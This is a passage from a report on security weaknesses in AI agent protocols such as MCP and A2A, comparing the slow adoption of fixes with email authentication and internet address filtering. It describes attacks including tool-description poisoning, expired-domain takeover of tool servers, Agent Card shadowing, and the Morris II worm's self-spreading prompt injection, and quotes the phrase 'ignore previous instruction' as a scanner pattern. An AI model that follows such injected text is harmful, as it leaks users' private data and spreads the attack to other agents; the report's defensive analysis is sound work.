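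The dead addresses are a clearer risk. About 117 host names no longer worked (5,095 × 0.023), and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over the server's name and receive requests from any agent still set up to call it. The buyer could also get a valid web certificate, so the host would not detect the change. The new server could then send agents malicious tool descriptions.

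Six domains is a small number, but more expire all the time, and someone could have bought all six for at most $72 a year. In a similar case on PyPI in May 2022, an attacker bought the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address, reset the maintainer's password and published a version of the package ctx that stole access keys. Three years later, PyPI began checking for expired domains itself, and within a few months it had stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses. A tool server registry could run the same check on its listings every day.

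Hosts could protect themselves too. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper about websites that load material from other domains, notes that an expired domain can go unnoticed for months. Its simplest rule blocks any domain registered after a chosen date. An MCP host with that rule would refuse an expired domain that someone had since re-registered, but it would also refuse a legitimate server on a new domain until the user made an exception.

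GitHub accounts have the same weakness. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers and found 1,379 with links that no longer worked. For 212 of those, the GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account, so a stranger could claim the old name and end the automatic redirection to the new one. These counts are upper limits, because GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repository names even when the account name is free.

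Name checks don't solve this, because they test who controls a domain or account today. In the official registry, someone who bought an expired domain could put a new key in its DNS records and apparently publish under the former owner's name.

### A remote server has no version to inspect

Once a developer has published a version of an npm package, nobody can change its contents, which helps anyone trying to catch an attacker. Koi's researchers could compare version 1.0.16 of the fake Postmark server with 1.0.15 and find the added line. A company can also record the hash of a version it has examined and refuse anything else.

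The operator of a remote server, by contrast, can replace the program at any moment without publishing a new version, and users can't download the old and new programs to compare them. Bustan points out that even if the operator has put source code on GitHub, the running server may use different code. A published entry in the official registry can't change, but it contains only the server's address, which stays the same whatever program runs there. A remote version of the fake Postmark server could have copied emails only on Mondays, and a researcher who tested it on another day would have missed the copying.

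People use websites even though every website has this property. But the same-origin policy stops an ordinary weather site from accessing the visitor's calendar, and an agent's context has no such barrier. Remote servers do have one advantage, since their code never runs on the user's machine.

The operator may also depend on people the user has never heard of. UpGuard found that Smithery itself, rather than GitHub, ran the registry's most-used server for GitHub, and that the code came from the repository of a user called GigaChatTester. Anyone who broke into that account could have changed a tool that other people's agents were calling thousands of times a month.

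### Descriptions that code scanners don't read

Package registries look for malware in code, such as a script that collects passwords. That search can miss tool poisoning, because the harmful instruction is in the tool's description and the program may be clean. Li and Gao focus on this distinction in their study and wrote a scanner that examined both code and descriptions. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Researchers had published most of those 18 as demonstrations.

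Eighteen is a very low count for a collection this size, and the rate is far lower than in the earlier study of 83 servers. Li and Gao searched for fixed word combinations, such as variants of "ignore previous instruction", and for attention-seeking labels. An attacker who writes in polite business English would escape that search, so their result is better read as a minimum.

The official registry can't easily run such a search because it doesn't hold the tool descriptions that the model reads. The server sends those when a client connects. The description field in a registry entry is a summary of at most 100 characters for people browsing the catalogue. Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of these summaries changed within 30 days, but notes that this doesn't show how often the tool descriptions changed.

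Bharti's results are still useful to a marketplace that wants to recheck its listings. He recommends rechecking an entry whenever the hash of its text changes and reviewing the whole catalogue at intervals. In the last month of his data, that would have meant about 39 rechecks a day, which is manageable for a program and perhaps for a small team. Rechecking just the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would catch only about a fifth of the existing servers whose summaries changed next, and none of the new arrivals.

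A registry could apply the same method to the real tool descriptions by connecting to each remote server, storing its list of tools and publishing the list's hash. Hosts could then compare the stored list with the one they receive. A hostile server might recognize the registry's machines and show them a harmless list, much as researchers in 2012 got malware past Bouncer, Google's scanner for Android apps. But a host that received a different list from the registry's would have a reason to stop before its model read it.

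## How one agent vouches for another

Agents that use A2A can pass a task along a chain of companies, and each agent has to decide how much to trust the one before it. Suppose Maya asks an AI travel agent for a hotel room in Lisbon costing no more than €400. The travel agent sends the request to a hotel's agent, which charges Maya's card through a payment tool. The payment tool never deals with Maya directly, so it relies on the hotel's agent to report what she asked for.

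### From Agent Card to booking

A2A begins with an Agent Card, a short file in which an agent describes itself. The hotel's card, in shortened form, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Hotel Booking Agent",
  "description": "Books rooms at a hotel in Lisbon",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agent.hotel.example/a2a" }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "hotelLogin": {
      "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" }
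    }
  }
}
```

The booking then goes as follows:

1. The hotel publishes the card at a fixed address on its website.
2. The travel agent reads the card and picks one of the login methods it lists, such as OAuth or an API key.
3. The travel agent obtains credentials for that method. A2A doesn't define how.
4. It sends a message requesting a room and attaches the credentials to the web request.
5. The hotel agent checks the credentials and opens a task with its own ID. If it needs Maya's dates, it pauses the task and asks.
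6. When the room is booked, the hotel agent marks the task as complete and returns the confirmation.

Red Hat (2025) points out that A2A handles identity in the web request rather than in the message it carries. Once the hotel's software has checked the credentials and passed the text to its model, nothing in the text proves who sent it.

### "Secure by default"

When Google launched A2A in April 2025, it listed "secure by default" among the protocol's design principles and promised authentication on a par with OpenAPI, the format for documenting web interfaces. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2026) sets out what developers have to do under version 1.0:

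| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypting connections in production | Required |
| Checking credentials on every request | Required, according to what the card declares |
| Limiting each caller to its own tasks | Required, but each agent sets its own access rules |
| Declaring a login method on the card | Optional |
| Signing the card | Optional |
| Verifying a card's signature before trusting it | Recommended |
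| Obtaining credentials | Outside the protocol |

The specification requires a server to authenticate each request according to its "declared authentication requirements", but it doesn't require the server to declare any, so an agent with no login can comply. OpenAPI also lets developers describe a login method without making them use one. Google's comparison with OpenAPI was accurate, but "secure by default" normally means that protection is on unless someone turns it off.

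The login rules were also unfinished a month after the launch, when the login company Auth0 (2025) wrote that it was working with Google Cloud to define them. Ghumare's guide to version 1.0 still includes a sample server with authentication turned off. That is reasonable for a test on the developer's own machine, but people copy samples into other projects.

A2A nevertheless started ahead of MCP, which launched with no authorization rules. Version 1.0 of A2A broke compatibility with older software in March 2026, and the working group could have used that release to require a login for all but public agents. Such a change gets harder as A2A spreads. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 150 organizations supported it by April, up from about 50 a year earlier, though support may mean little more than an endorsement.

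### What a signed card proves

If the travel agent fetches the card from the hotel's website over an encrypted connection, it has good evidence that the card came from that site. But it may instead find the card in a catalogue, and A2A has no official catalogue. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* warns about two attacks that use cards. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card. In the version Ghumare describes, the attacker changes only the web address, so the travel agent sends Maya's details to the attacker. Context poisoning is tool poisoning applied to cards. The attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions, where the travel agent's model will read them.

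A signature helps against shadowing. The hotel puts its card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs it with a private key. The travel agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the hotel's public key. If anyone has changed the web address, the check fails. A2A gained a field for signatures in July 2025 but did not specify the exact method until version 1.0, 11 months after the protocol's launch.

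Because signing is optional, an attacker can remove the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the removal. An attacker can also sign a false card with a new key and include a link to that key. The travel agent must therefore already have a record of which key belongs to the hotel. Even then, as Ghumare notes, it must decide separately whether to trust the hotel with the work.

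Some protocols, such as the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), build identity in more deeply. ANP gives each agent an identity tied to a cryptographic key. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares ANP with MCP, A2A and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats. It rates each protocol on twelve weaknesses, including missing identity checks and unsigned updates. Each rating multiplies likelihood by impact, both on a scale of 1 to 3, so a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 give 6, which counts as high risk.

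The researchers rated MCP and Agora mostly high risk, A2A in the middle and ANP lowest, though not low on every point. These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on records of real attacks. The researchers also assumed that A2A agents log in through OAuth, which the specification doesn't require, so an A2A agent without a login deserves a worse rating. An agent with a signed Agent Card may deserve a better one, because the paper describes the cards as unsigned, although A2A had supported signatures since the previous July.

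### What the payment tool knows about Maya

Suppose that every agent in Maya's chain logs in properly, and that the hotel agent asks the payment tool to charge her card €650. With an ordinary access token issued to the hotel agent, the payment tool can verify very little:

| Claim | Can the payment tool verify it? |
|---|---|
| The request came from the hotel agent | Yes |
| The hotel agent may use the payment tool | Yes |
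| The booking began with Maya | No |
| The travel agent passed on her request accurately | No |
| Maya agreed to pay €650 | No |

A2A's role labels don't show whether a person or an agent wrote a message. Any message that a client sends to a server has the role "user", so the travel agent's message to the hotel agent is labeled "user" even though Maya didn't write it.

The travel agent could hand Maya's own access token down the chain, but then every agent that received the token could use it.

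A2A lets the hotel agent pause its task and request authorization, and the travel agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to Maya. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that any resulting credential go straight to the agent that needs it, so that the agents in between can't read it. According to Ghumare, the pause grants no permission, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. These rules are sensible, but the hotel agent writes the explanation of the request and the travel agent may reword it, so Maya could approve "the hotel payment" without seeing the amount.

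### Trusted hosts on Unix

Berkeley's trusted-machine lists relied on similar vouching in the 1980s. An administrator kept the list in a file called `hosts.equiv`, and anyone with an account on a listed machine could log in to an account of the same name without a password. Users could add their own exceptions in a file called `.rhosts`. The server checked which machine a login request came from and accepted the user name that machine supplied.

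This was convenient, and it spared people from sending passwords over a network where others might read them. But if machine A trusted B and B trusted C, an intruder on C could log in to B and from there to A, even though A's administrator had never listed C. The Morris worm read both files to find more machines to attack. Some Sun workstations came with a `hosts.equiv` file containing only a plus sign, which meant they trusted every machine.

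The server had no independent evidence of who the user was. It also relied on a careful administrator running the other machine, which became less likely once people had Unix computers of their own. In 1995 the Finnish researcher Tatu Ylönen released SSH, which lets users prove their identity with cryptographic keys, and it gradually replaced the Berkeley login programs.

A2A avoids part of this problem when agents use proper credentials, because an attacker can't pose as the hotel agent just by forging a network address, as in the attack Bellovin described. But if an attacker takes over the real hotel agent, the payment tool, like machine A, correctly identifies its neighbour and then accepts what the neighbour reports about a user the tool has never dealt with directly.

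### Recording each delegate in a token

OAuth has had a partial remedy since 2020, an extension called token exchange. The travel agent gives a login server Maya's token and its own credentials. It receives a new token that is valid only at the hotel agent and names both Maya and the travel agent. The hotel agent then exchanges that token for one to use at the payment tool. The contents might look like this:

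```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "charge",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the person the agents act for, `aud` is the service that may accept the token, and `act` lists the agents, with the current one outermost. The payment tool can now check that the request traces back to Maya's login and refuse to charge anyone else's card. The login server can also narrow the permissions at each exchange. If something goes wrong, investigators have a record of the agents involved.

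The record is less useful for preventing a bad payment. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider Maya and the hotel agent, but it must not base its decision on earlier agents, which are listed only for information. The arrangement also needs login servers that everyone trusts, which is easy within one company but harder for a travel firm, a hotel and a payment company that have never worked together.

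The token still doesn't contain Maya's €400 limit. Another OAuth extension, published in 2023, can add details such as an amount and a payee. With both extensions, the payment tool could reject the €650 charge without interpreting anyone's message. A2A allows developers to use them but doesn't require either.

### A genuine agent with a harmful message

A record of delegates doesn't stop prompt injection. Suppose a guest posts a hotel review containing instructions for AI agents to send the traveller's passport number to the hotel. The hotel agent includes the review in its reply. The travel agent can verify that the reply came from the hotel agent, but its model may still follow the guest's instructions. The NSA warns that such text can pass from agent to agent when each one's output becomes the next one's input.

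Researchers have made injected text spread in this way. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm for AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after the worm of 1988:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to copy the email's text and include private data.
2. The recipient's assistant stores the email with the user's other messages.
3. When the assistant later drafts a reply to someone, it looks up related emails and finds the malicious one.
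4. The model follows the instructions, so the reply contains both private data and a copy of the instructions.
5. The next person's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle begins again.

Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) found similar spreading among agents that worked together on a task. Lee and Tiwari significantly reduced the spread by combining other defences with labels that helped models distinguish another agent's messages from a user's. A2A's "user" label removes this distinction at each step unless the developer adds another label.

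Both teams used 2024 models in laboratories, and some later models resist injected text much better. The experiments show that such a worm can work, but not how far one would spread today.

The hotel agent could use the information-flow labels described earlier to mark the review as a stranger's text. It could put the label in the free-form metadata field of an A2A message, but the A2A specification defines no labels for trust or secrecy. The travel agent, like an MCP host, would also have to decide whose labels to accept.

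### Signed instructions for payments

Payments outside A2A received stronger protection from the start. In September 2025, five months after launching A2A, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 other organizations. AP2 runs alongside A2A and uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a buyer or seller has agreed to. It has three main kinds:

- **Intent mandate:** The buyer signs the conditions for a purchase that an agent may make later, such as a price limit and an expiry date.
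- **Cart mandate:** The seller and the buyer sign the exact items and price.
- **Payment mandate:** The bank and card network receive proof of the buyer's authorization and learn that an agent was involved.

If Maya signs an intent mandate with a €400 limit, the payment tool can verify her signature and reject the €650 charge. It doesn't have to trust the travel agent or the hotel agent, because neither can change the limit without invalidating the signature.

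The mandate protects only the terms it contains. An attacker could still persuade the travel agent to choose a terrible hotel for €399. A signature also can't show that Maya read the terms or that they match what she asked the agent for. But these are much smaller risks than letting the hotel agent decide how much she agreed to pay.

### Does liability explain the difference?

Google launched both protocols, so company-wide indifference to signatures can't explain why A2A lacked them. The difference may be that someone clearly has to pay for a fraudulent card charge. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the card networks' rules divide most of the remaining losses between banks and merchants. When a buyer denies ordering something, a signed mandate helps settle who pays. If an agent leaks Maya's emails, no comparable rules assign the loss, and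 she may never find out which agent did it.

The history of chip cards supports this explanation. The technology dates from the 1990s, but most American shops still swiped magnetic stripes in the early 2010s. Under the card networks' usual rules, the bank that issued a card covered the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. In October 2015 the major networks moved that loss to the merchant if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. Many merchants installed chip readers around or soon after the deadline.

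Online shopping is a counterexample. In 1997 Visa and Mastercard published Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), which let buyers and merchants sign the details of a purchase. Banks and merchants already had rules for dividing losses, but SET still failed because buyers needed special software and certificates. Shops kept accepting ordinary card numbers over encrypted connections.

Liability therefore gives companies a reason to want signed instructions, but they also need a system that people will use. AP2 has an advantage over SET because many phones can now store a signing key and unlock it with a fingerprint. Payments are also easier to sign than most tasks, because an amount, a payee and an expiry date can describe much of what Maya agreed to, while "plan a nice weekend" can't be reduced to a few fields that a program can check. Clear liability for leaked data might push developers to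 record delegations properly, but they would still need an equivalent of the mandate for open-ended requests.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a request for information about securing AI agents. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues list the request and the concept paper as the initiative's output up to October.

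The concept paper proposes a project in which NIST and technology companies would test existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, on agents. It asks how an agent should prove that it has authority to act for a person, how to connect the agent's identity to that person's, and how to keep a reliable record of the agent's actions. It also looks beyond identity and asks how to limit the damage from prompt injection.

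The project would concentrate on agents within organizations, which is a sensible place to start because one company can choose a login server and require all its agents to use it. Maya's booking involves several companies and a customer who works for none of them, so the companies would still have to agree on whose record of her wishes to accept.

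## Why fixes to email and internet addressing took decades

NIST's proposed project can begin inside one company because a company can require all its own software to change. Email and internet addressing never had an owner who could require that. Engineers specified ways to check senders and source addresses years ago, but these checks had to be added to protocols already in wide use, and each independent operator had to decide whether to install them.

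### Why nobody wants to go first

A simple model explains much of the delay. A party adopts a security measure when the benefits exceed the cost:

*p* + *e* × *s* > *c*

Here *p* is the benefit the party gets on its own, *e* is the extra benefit it would get if everyone else adopted too, *s* is the share who have already adopted, and *c* is the cost.

Suppose *p* = 1, *e* = 10 and *c* = 4. The first adopter gives up 4 and gains 1, so nobody goes first. Adopting is worthwhile only when 1 + 10*s* > 4, so *s* must exceed 0.3. If everyone adopted, each party would gain 11 and give up 4, but adoption can stay at zero indefinitely.

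Economists use similar models for telephones and other products that become more useful as more people own them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied the same problem of getting adoption started for security protocols. In the illustration, adoption can start if the cost falls below 1, if the private benefit rises above 4, or if 30% of the parties move together. SSH, which replaced Berkeley's login programs, had a high private benefit because one administrator could install it at both ends of a connection and be safer the same day.

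Real parties also differ in how much they gain from a fix. A bank gains more from proving its identity than a hobbyist does, so it may adopt the fix early, but that helps the others only if enough parties have similarly strong reasons to adopt it.

### When refusing traffic pays

Installing a check achieves little until someone refuses the traffic that fails it. Suppose a server receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 20 attacks, and each successful attack does ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing one legitimate request. Let *s* be the share of legitimate requests that carry the new proof of identity, and assume that no attacker has it.

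If the server refuses every request that lacks proof, it turns away 1,000 × (1 − *s*) legitimate requests but avoids harm equal to 200 wrongly refused requests (20 × 10). Refusing is therefore better only when 1,000 × (1 − *s*) < 200, which means *s* must be above 0.8. These numbers are also illustrative.

While adoption grows from 30% to 80%, servers may still accept requests without proof, so an attacker loses little by leaving it out. This weakens the reason to adopt, because much of the benefit depends on other people refusing requests that lack proof.

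If each attack did 40 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold would be lower, and refusing would be worthwhile once *s* passed 0.2. If half the attackers could get valid proof of their own, as a spammer can by buying a domain, refusing would stop only ten attacks. The threshold would then rise to 0.9, assuming the original ratio of harm.

### Three checks on an email's sender

Early mail servers accepted any sender's address. Three later measures let the receiving server check it against records that a domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS):

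1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** The owner lists the machines that may send the domain's email. The receiving server checks that the machine contacting it is on the list.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** The sending server signs the message. The receiving server fetches the domain's public key and checks the signature.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance):** The receiving server checks that the domain in the "From" line is one that passed SPF or DKIM. If it isn't, the owner's published policy asks the server to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

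DMARC is necessary because an email has two sender addresses, one for failure notices and one that the reader sees. SPF checks only the first, so a fraudster can pass SPF with their own domain and still show the reader a bank's address.

These records help only when domain owners publish them and receivers check them, so neither side gains by acting alone. The checks also reject some legitimate mail. Forwarded mail can fail SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the sender's list of approved servers. A mailing list that adds a footer to a message breaks the message's DKIM signature.

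*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) describes a daily scan of the million most popular domains. In July 2026, about 618,000 of them, or roughly 62%, had an SPF record. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reported almost the same share, 60.2%, from an earlier scan of a top-million list, and 56.5% across 12.8 million domains.

Some domain owners haven't taken even the easiest step. The owner of a domain that never sends email can publish a one-line SPF record telling receivers to accept no email in its name. In the larger scan, only 10.4% of the domains without a mail server had any SPF record, and about half of those records contained that instruction.

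DMARC shows the gap between adoption and enforcement more clearly. Berezin found DMARC records on 458,467 domains, but only 46.9% of those, or about 21.5% of the million, were set to request that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. The enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days, two years after Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record. Both adoption and enforcement are lower among less popular domains. DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a security vendor's scan of 5.5 million domains, found records on 30.4% and enforcement on 12.8%.

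An owner who wants to enforce DMARC faces something like the 80% threshold within its own organization. A company may send newsletters, invoices and support replies through three outside services. Until all three pass the checks, a strict policy blocks some of the company's own mail. The usual advice is to start with a policy of "none", read the reports that receivers send back, fix the failures and then tighten the policy. But the most common record in Berezin's data, on 58,064 domains, sets the policy to "none" and gives no address for reports, so those owners aren't protected and don't get the information they would need to enforce DMARC.

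In a comment on Berezin's article, a man who runs mail servers for his family explained why he hadn't adopted a stricter policy. He already had trouble getting mail into Gmail and Hotmail, feared that a stricter policy would make it worse, and had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that a stricter policy was safer than it felt and would mainly disrupt mailing lists, which break anyway. If Berezin is right, the man overestimated the risk, but his decision was still reasonable given what he expected.

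DMARC was also slow to reach the standards track. The original specification came out in 2015 as an informational document, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, moved it to the standards track on 20 May 2026. Serious work on that revision had begun in 2019, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The abstract of the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* still describes the domain owner's policy as a "preference" that receivers may take into account.

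### Filtering forged source addresses

Source address filtering is simpler than any of the email checks. A network's operator knows which addresses its customers use, so a router near the edge of the network can drop any outgoing packet with a different source address. Ferguson and Senie (2000) called the method "simple, effective, and straightforward" in *Network Ingress Filtering*. Engineers know the document as BCP 38, from its number in the IETF's "best current practice" series.

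Attackers often forge source addresses to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to many servers under the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. In 2018, forged addresses helped attackers direct 1.35 terabits of traffic per second at GitHub.

Filtering outgoing packets stops a network's customers from attacking others with forged packets, but it doesn't protect the network from forged packets that arrive from elsewhere. Filtering "benefits other people's networks", while the operator who installs it bears the cost (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019, *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*).

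This is a harder problem than the 30% threshold. A network benefits when others filter, whether or not it does so itself, so their adoption gives it no reason to follow. Both *p* and *e* are close to zero, and the cost exceeds them at any value of *s*.

Tests by volunteers show almost no progress in blocking forged packets. CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, provides a program that sends forged packets from a volunteer's network and checks whether they get out. Internet Society (2013) reported the project's estimate that about 25% of networks let them out. Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter did so in the year to August 2019, with no measurable increase in filtering over the previous decade. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* listed 202 of 777 networks (26%) as at least partly open to forgery. These tests used IPv4, the older and still common form of internet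 address, and excluded machines behind address-sharing routers.

Remote tests show much less filtering. *OSAVRoute* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used misconfigured devices that forward a packet without replacing its source address, and found no outgoing filter in 84.2% of the 3,310 networks tested in spring 2025. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several methods in January 2026 and found consistent outgoing filtering in 11.0% of 2,648 IPv4 networks.

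The methods disagree mainly because they reach different networks. Volunteers had not recently tested 95.3% of the networks in the spring 2025 study. People who install a testing program probably care more about security than average, while networks with a misconfigured device may be worse run than average. The mix of countries also affects the results. In the January data, filtering was present on 3.7% of the 2,210 address blocks tested in Brazil, 1.2% of the 1,276 in India, and 41.6% of the 339 in the United States. The recommendation to filter is 26 years old, and the true share of networks that follow it is probably between 11% and 74%.

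Persuasion hasn't helped much. Luckie's team sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test. After the emails stopped, networks kept making repairs at the same rate, so the emails probably had no effect. Since 2014 operators have been able to join MANRS, a voluntary programme that recommends filtering. Members were no more likely than others to filter in 2019, but in the 2026 data 37.5% of members did so consistently, compared with 10.1% of non-members. That gap may exist because careful operators are more likely to join. Only 1.6% of networks are members.

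The model fits less well for incoming packets. A network can also protect itself by dropping packets that arrive from outside with one of its own addresses as the source, yet in January 2026, 66.6% of tested IPv4 networks had no such filter anywhere. A private benefit evidently isn't enough if operators don't notice it. Luckie and colleagues cite a survey of 84 operators who lacked the time and knowledge to maintain filters, and conclude that the remaining networks would probably change only if manufacturers turned filtering on by default.

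### Eight retrofits compared

The table includes four other upgrades. DNSSEC signs DNS answers. RPKI provides signed records of which network may announce which addresses to the rest of the internet. IPv6, which replaces IPv4 and supplies many more addresses, is included to show how fast the internet can change rather than as a security fix. HTTPS encrypts web traffic and checks the website's identity.

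| Measure | Specified | Current adoption |
|---|---:|---|
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users |
| Source address filtering | 2000 | 11% of networks in combined tests, 74% in volunteers' tests (outgoing, IPv4) |
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95% to 99% of pages opened in Chrome |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Under 10% of domains |
| SPF | 2006 | 62% of the top million domains |
| DKIM | 2007 | No reliable count |
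| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% of announced routes |
| DMARC | 2015 | 46% of the top million domains, 21.5% with enforcement |

The figures for IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI come from Bucknall and colleagues, and the HTTPS range is Google's count since about 2020. DKIM use is hard to count because each domain chooses the names under which it publishes its keys, and outsiders can't list those names. The percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other. The RPKI figure, for example, counts routes with a signed record, but not the networks that reject a route when the record contradicts it.

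HTTPS is the clearest success, but it took a long time. Bucknall and colleagues report that card industry rules made payment sites adopt it early, but half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. Certificates cost money, and installing them was difficult even for experts. Adoption spread because Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016.

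In the model, free certificates lowered *c*, and the warnings raised *p* because a site without HTTPS looked unsafe to visitors. Unlike with email authentication, a website could also switch to HTTPS without waiting for anyone else, because browsers already supported it.

A machine that has only an IPv6 address can't talk directly to one that has only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to run both systems. They couldn't save the cost of running IPv4 until almost everyone else had moved to IPv6.

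### Whether agent protocols face the same obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols will run into the same practical and economic obstacles. The practical ones include the cost of installation, slower connections and the need to keep old software working. Supporting an old version can itself be dangerous, because an attacker may choose to use it. The economic ones include the problem of being the first to adopt. People also compare the price of a secure version with that of the insecure one they already have, and may refuse to pay extra even if they would have paid the full price at the start.

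Their argument rests mainly on network effects. Once many people have adopted one version of a protocol, it is hard to coordinate moving them all to a safer one. They say the internet's difficulties should count as a "lower bound" for what agent protocols could face, but they don't claim to have shown that MCP already has a security deficit.

The general warning is sound, but "lower bound" is too strong. MCP as a whole has network effects, but many individual fixes don't. For example, a host can sandbox a local tool server even if no other host does.

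Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge another difference. Many weaknesses in agents have no reliable fix, so slow adoption isn't yet the main obstacle. The weaknesses also change as companies update their models, which makes the remaining risk harder to predict. But an updated model can also resist more attacks without any change to the protocol or the tool servers, which had no equivalent in email.

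### Which fixes pay the adopter alone

The model suggests sorting the fixes for agents by who has to act and who benefits:

| Fix | Who has to act | Does it pay without others? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe database queries and limits on web requests | Tool server's developer | Yes |
| Refusing callers without a token on a private server | Tool server's operator | Yes, if its users' clients can log in |
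| Sandboxes and pinned tool descriptions | Host's developer | Yes |
| Waiting before installing a new package version | User | Yes, if someone else finds the malware first |
| Issuer identifiers that prevent mix-up attacks | Login servers and clients | No |
| Client metadata documents | Clients and login servers | No |
| Trust and secrecy labels on tool results | Tool servers and hosts | No |
| Signed Agent Cards | Agents on both sides | No |
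| Removing the listing of an abandoned server | Former operator | No, the benefit goes to others |
| Marking a stranger's text before sending it to another agent | Sending agent's developer | No, most of the benefit goes to the next agent's user |

The first three fixes can work without wide adoption. If they spread slowly, the likely cause is that people don't notice the benefit or don't have time, which also held back incoming address filters. Zhou and colleagues' study of remote MCP servers supports this. Most of the servers they tested didn't properly enforce PKCE, the protection against stolen authorization codes, although their operators could have done so without locking out any compliant client.

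Unlike the other measures, waiting before installing a new release can become less effective as more people do it. People who install a release immediately sometimes discover that it is malicious, and if everyone waited a week, this would happen less often. Automatic scanners reduce this problem because they can check new releases immediately.

Issuer identifiers follow the same path as DMARC, since clients generally still accept replies that lack one. A client that rejected such replies today would cut its users off from every login server that hadn't updated, so it makes sense to wait. But attackers can exploit the gap until enough login servers send the identifier for clients to require it, and someone has to decide when that is.

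The same threshold applies to one of the remedies that Bucknall and colleagues take from the history of HTTPS. They suggest that MCP's software kits could warn users who connect to an unverified server. But official badges are so rare on the marketplace Smithery that a warning based on them would appear for more than nine in ten servers, and users would soon ignore it. Bucknall and colleagues also propose free tools for checking and certifying servers, which would have to come before the warnings.

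The last two fixes in the table resemble outgoing address filters. Someone who has stopped running a tool server gains nothing by cleaning up its registry entry, so registries are better placed to deal with expired domains.

### A registration method that stays as a fallback

MCP has already tried to replace one weak security mechanism. Since November 2025 the specification has preferred client metadata documents to dynamic client registration, which lets strangers register under any name. Under the current rules from Model Context Protocol, a client that supports every method should try them in this order:

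1. Use an ID that it arranged with the login server in advance.
2. Use its metadata document, if the login server advertises support for this.
3. Register dynamically, if the login server offers it.
4. Ask the user to enter the details by hand.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the third step as a case in which backwards compatibility has already affected MCP's security. It looks like an early sign of lock-in. A client that drops dynamic registration loses access to login servers that support no other method, and an operator that turns it off loses older clients. As long as both sides keep it, neither has much reason to drop it quickly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 46% of the servers with OAuth still advertised dynamic registration.

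The new method also benefits client developers themselves, because a metadata document works with any login server that supports the method. With dynamic registration, a client has to keep a separate ID for each login server and register again if a tool server moves to a different one. This benefit should make the switch easier than the switch to DMARC enforcement, where a domain owner risks losing mail.

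The old method's future depends on *Spec Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation* (2026), a rule adopted by Model Context Protocol's maintainers. The core maintainers don't have to remove a deprecated feature after the twelve-month minimum, and the document says some are expected to stay "much longer". A software development kit can also keep a removed feature for users of older versions.

The maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days for an active security risk, but only if nobody can reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Dynamic registration probably wouldn't qualify, even though researchers have published vulnerabilities in it, because a login server can reduce the risk by restricting return addresses.

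The maintainers also don't know the share of adopters, which is the most important figure in both models. According to the lifecycle document, the project has no shared data on which features people use. Anyone can count DMARC records by scanning DNS, but many MCP servers are inside companies, where outsiders can't reach them.

A year of overlap is normal in engineering and doesn't by itself prove that MCP is locked in. The evidence will be much stronger if login servers still depend on dynamic registration well after July 2027, the earliest the maintainers can remove it.

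### Evidence that MCP can still change

So far MCP's specification has changed far faster than email's. Its maintainers published five versions in 21 months, while the DMARC revision alone took about seven years. They have also been willing to break compatibility. In March 2025 they added batching, which let a program send several messages at once, and removed it three months later without a deprecation period. In July 2026 they removed sessions and the opening handshake. The maintainers said at the time that they didn't intend such breaks to be "the norm", and gave developers ten weeks between the release candidate and the final text.

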